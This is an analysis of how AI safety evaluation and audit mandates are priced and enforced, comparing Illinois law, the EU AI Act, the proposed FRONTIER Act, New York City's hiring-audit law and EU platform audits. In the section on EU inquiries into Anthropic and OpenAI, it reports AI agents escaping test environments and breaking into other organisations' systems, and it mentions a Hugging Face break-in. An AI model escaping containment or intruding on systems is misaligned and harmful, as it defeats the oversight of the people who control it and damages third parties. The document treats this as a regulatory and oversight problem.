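Suppose a sound fuel credit and its replacement each cost $1, the penalty is 50 cents, and the chance that a doubtful credit is voided, *v*, is 10%. The doubtful credit is then worth 85 cents. The 15-cent discount reflects the chance that the regulator will catch the fault. If inspectors never visit, *v* is zero and a credit for fuel that was never made sells for the full dollar. Owners of dirty cars and sellers of risky bonds had a similar reason to value a pass more than an accurate result.

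Higher prices don't guarantee quality either, but restricting supply to better projects would usually raise prices. Malte Toetzke, who worked on the carbon credit review, argues in TUM (2024) that allowing credits only for projects that couldn't get other funding would make credits more expensive and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions. This would still depend on correctly identifying which projects couldn't get other funding.

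In the hypothetical AI market, a price near $100,000 could mean that the evaluator's work is lenient, or that better software lets the evaluator run rigorous tests at a quarter of the cost. A low price is therefore only a reason to check the work.

### How AI evaluations compare

AI evaluations share some features with the markets whose certificates reliably track what they certify, but they lack the most important one, an agreed way to measure quality automatically.

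| Feature | Best example | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument measures the product | Sulphur dioxide monitors | Computers can log tests and running time, but not how good the tests were |
| Units are alike | Tons of sulphur dioxide | An hour spent on biology isn't equivalent to an hour spent on cybersecurity |
| The regulator needs no estimate of what would otherwise have happened | Sulphur dioxide allowances | It can confirm that work took place, but not that the law caused it |
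| Someone else can confirm the seller's report | Metered electricity | The developer's access logs can confirm that an evaluator used the model |
| Gaps in the data count against whoever reports them | Broken chimney monitors | Existing laws don't require this, but a registry could |

Outright fraud like Clean Green Fuel's should be fairly easy to prevent. A registry could ask the developer for logs showing when the evaluator used the model, how many tests it ran and how much computing power it used. An evaluator that invented a report would need the developer's help to invent matching logs. The registry could learn little from the logs about whether the evaluator chose good tests, so careless work could still pass.

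Developers already pay for or accept some evaluations voluntarily, which creates a problem like the one with New Hampshire's existing renewable plants. Suppose a law requires 350 certificates a year, and the field already does enough work to earn 150. The registry would record 350 retired certificates, but the law would have added at most 200 certificates' worth of work. A legislature could count the existing work before setting the quota, but developers might then delay evaluations until they could earn certificates for them.

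The sulphur dioxide rule on missing data would be worth copying. If a developer refused an evaluator access to its safeguards, or cut off access after three days, the registry could require the evaluator to assume the worst in its report about whatever it couldn't test. Without such a rule, a short and poorly informed evaluation can look better than a thorough one because it finds fewer faults.

The carbon credit record may make AI certificates look harder to check than they are. A regulator can plant a fault in an AI system and see whether an evaluator finds it, but cannot observe how much of a forest would have disappeared without a carbon project. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than carbon projects, so a regulator could examine each evaluator closely. These advantages apply mainly to faults the regulator knows how to create, so grading an adequacy assessment could still involve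 almost as much guesswork as setting a forest's baseline.

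## How are evaluation mandates enforced, and do firms comply?

No company had faced a fine for skipping a frontier safety audit by early December 2026, because the first such audits aren't due until 2028. The best evidence on compliance comes from two mandates outside frontier safety, one for hiring software in New York City and one for large online platforms in the European Union. Both show where enforcement tends to fail.

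An audit mandate can fail at five steps. A company may deny that the law covers it, or accept that it does but never hire an auditor. The auditor may do poor work, or may find a violation that redactions then hide from officials. Finally, officials may know about the violation but do nothing or lack the power to act. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a violation leads to consequences in about 33% of cases. If the first step works only 20% of the time, the figure falls to 8%, and a larger fine does little to help.

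### Fines in Illinois

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, only the state's attorney general can sue a company for violations. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

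Such fines can't deter a company that has a lot to gain from a violation. Suppose the cautious developer in the earlier example would lose $20 million in sales by waiting a week for its outside testers to finish. Releasing the model early would break its own framework, which the act punishes, but the company would come out $19 million ahead even after paying the full fine. Skipping the audit could also be cheaper than paying for a thorough one, at least in the first year.

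The penalty clause has gaps too. It applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report serious incidents. It doesn't mention developers that hire an auditor and then withhold documents, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without those documents doesn't meet the act's requirement.

DLA Piper confirms that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue based on a report that the likely defendant has redacted. Poor audits would be even harder to challenge, because Illinois gave its officials no explicit power to write rules defining a proper audit (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also doubts that any state government has the capacity to run a complex audit programme for technology companies based elsewhere.

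Lawsuits by injured people may put more pressure on developers than the fines do. The act doesn't allow private lawsuits over violations, but it leaves other legal remedies in place. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become evidence in litigation and "roadmaps for regulators" looking for weaknesses. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. If companies run their audits through lawyers for this reason, the threat of lawsuits could make the reports less candid.

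### Investigations in the European Union

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

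*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's procedure. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, whereas an Illinois auditor has no comparable right.

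Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. In urgent cases, it can act sooner, including by keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a violation. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 does not begin until August 2027.

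#### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers may come from the summer's hacking incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, the Commission's AI Office sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

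Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply because it exempts research. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

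Under the official's theory, the Commission could punish an escape but couldn't require better containment beforehand. The broader theory would let the Commission examine a company's precautions before anything went wrong, but is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. The companies may well go to court over which theory applies.

### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The main US bill would allow higher fines than the states do. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, and it would also let the federal attorney general ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general could bring the same cases if they opted in. The table shows the largest fine for one violation that lasts a year at a hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue, assuming the states would treat it as a single first violation.

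| Law or bill | Who can seek or impose a fine | Maximum | Largest fine in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion |
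| FRONTIER Act | Federal attorney general, and state ones that opt in | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million |

The bill's daily fines don't depend on a company's size. The maximum fine for a year would be 0.7% of the imaginary company's revenue, but more than seven times what the smallest "large" developer had earned in three years. A court could set a lower amount.

#### Emergency orders

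The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that a company uses only internally. The secretary would normally give the company a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if new findings showed that the danger remained. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

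A company could challenge the law's constitutionality in court at any time, but it couldn't contest a provisional order on other grounds until a final order replaced it. The secretary could also pick the hearing officer. If the suspended model earned $20 billion a year, a mistaken 45-day order could cost the company about $2.5 billion. A loss that large is a reason to review orders carefully, but also to expect that a cautious secretary would wait too long to issue one.

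Without a set procedure, officials have to improvise. Bullock describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Anthropic got no due process, and the legal basis was open to question. The bill would make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

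#### Between a finding and an emergency

The bill sets no fine for ignoring an IVO's recommended corrections, and the secretary can't restrict a model unless the risk is imminent. If an IVO found weak biology safeguards that nobody seemed about to exploit, officials could do little more than order another assessment or fine the company for filing its response late.

Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. Commerce might be able to fill it through regulations, but Bullock would prefer a clear rule in the statute because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Congress could, for example, set a deadline for corrections, with a fine for each day a company is late, or let officials block a company's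 next release until it has made the corrections.

The emergency power also depends on someone reporting the danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post on LessWrong, points out that only IVOs have a duty to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and estimates that IVOs would cover roughly five companies. It also criticizes the bill for giving officials no power to investigate, such as a right to demand documents. This is slightly overstated, because officials could request a top-tier company's full assessment and the material behind it. For other companies, officials would depend mostly on what the company or its auditor chose to report.

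The bill would help enforcement by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The Illinois General Assembly counts a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

The bill provides no money for anyone to read these reports and act on them. Its fees would cover only the register of developers, whereas Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering its whole act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another post on LessWrong, similarly criticizes the bill for doing little to set up its own regulator.

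### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves companies to decide for themselves whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool picks 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

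In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and an employer can decide that its tool doesn't. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, considers itself exempt or uses no such tool, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

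Nearly all published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't cover their tools. Published audits can therefore make an industry look better than it is.

The city did little to find out more. A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, so few would think to complain, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline didn't reach the right department. The auditors also found at least 17 apparent violations among 32 companies where city officials had found only one.

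Small fines don't fully explain this record. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of noncompliance could cost more than $500,000. Employers could ignore that risk because the city seldom looked for violations.

Frontier developers should find it harder to deny that a law covers them, because there are few of them and their revenue is usually well known. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that register, so a journalist could notice a missing name. But training compute is often secret, so a company near the threshold could claim to be below it, and the state would need some way to check.

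### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids this problem because the European Commission names the companies that need an audit. It designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The online retailer Zalando challenged its designation in court and lost in 2025.

Each of these companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks duties such as handling complaints, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing and reducing risks to society, and gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A company whose report is not fully positive has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

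Companies complied with the duty to get an audit and published the first reports in late 2024. Most of the auditors were large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia instead used Holistic AI, which specializes in auditing algorithms. The auditors still reached negative conclusions on some duties at several large platforms.

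The quality of the work is harder to judge. The law leaves many terms open, and auditors commonly relied on the platform's own definitions and benchmarks to decide whether it complied. This resembles the weakness in Illinois, where a developer that sets a high threshold for danger can pass more easily than a cautious one. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, although those were probably the duties on which readers most wanted an independent view.

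Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that a few very large platforms would buy audits from a few firms, which would give the platforms a good deal of influence over their auditors. The early negative conclusions suggest that the platforms didn't control the results completely, but they don't rule out influence over how thoroughly the auditors investigated.

The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from its own investigation, which it opened in 2023. It announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. The Commission therefore could not have relied on audits to build this case, though they may have led other companies to fix problems quietly. An AI regulator will probably also need its own investigators.

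### Penalties for evaluators

The Illinois act penalises developers but not auditors. An auditor that approves a developer after a superficial check faces no fine under the act and has no licence that could be revoked. The lead auditor's signature might make it easier to sue the auditing firm under other laws, but someone would first have to discover the poor work and prove that it caused harm.

The FRONTIER Act bans IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything important in their reports. However, its fines apply only to developers, so a dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. An unlicensed compliance auditor would not face that risk.

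If officials make certain findings about an IVO, the bill requires them to revoke its licence. The requirement is meant to stop them from going easy on a favoured firm, but officials who think revocation is too harsh may avoid making the finding. Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A regulator could make an evaluator repeat a poor assessment at its own expense, bar the person who led it from future work, or stop the evaluator from taking new clients for a year.

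### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company hid a test result from its auditor. Illinois bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

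These protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had misled its auditor would have to rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law, as would an employee of the audit firm whose boss had softened a finding. The act also doesn't list retaliation as a finable violation, which makes the general law more important.

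The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no protection for whistleblowers, even though employees could use its confidential system for reporting incidents. The June draft had a section on whistleblowers, which the Canary Institute called the draft's best-thought-out provision because it covered the whole industry and employees couldn't sign away their rights. Bullock considers the section weak because it protected only people who reported violations of federal law, whom many state laws already protect. Bullock's objection seems more important for frontier AI, since a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law.

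### When there are too few evaluators

A mandate is hard to enforce if companies can't find an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules on skill and independence to shrink the pool of auditors significantly in the short term. Accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

Illinois makes no exception for a company that searches for an auditor and fails to find one. The attorney general could sue, but the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is, and a court might be lenient with a company that had tried. The EU code of practice and the FRONTIER Act allow for a shortage of evaluators. This is fair to companies, but a company that wants to avoid evaluation could use the EU exception by searching half-heartedly.

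The European Commission may have the same difficulty when it appoints outside experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, and some of the most experienced evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, have current agreements with OpenAI. The Commission could still appoint them, since the rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone, but the company under investigation could formally object.

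A shortage of evaluators also protects bad ones, because a regulator can hardly remove an evaluator whose clients have no alternative. When the US Environmental Protection Agency took action against Genscape over fraudulent fuel credits, companies could keep trading because verification was voluntary. Under a mandate, developers who lost their only available evaluator would have to stop complying or wait for an exemption.

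A regulator could prepare for revoking an evaluator's licence by requiring all evaluators to keep records that another team could use to take over their work. It could also let the former evaluator's staff finish urgent work under outside supervision, or employ enough examiners of its own to fill in for a few months. These precautions would cost money even in years when no evaluator failed, but without them the threat to revoke a licence would be hard to believe.
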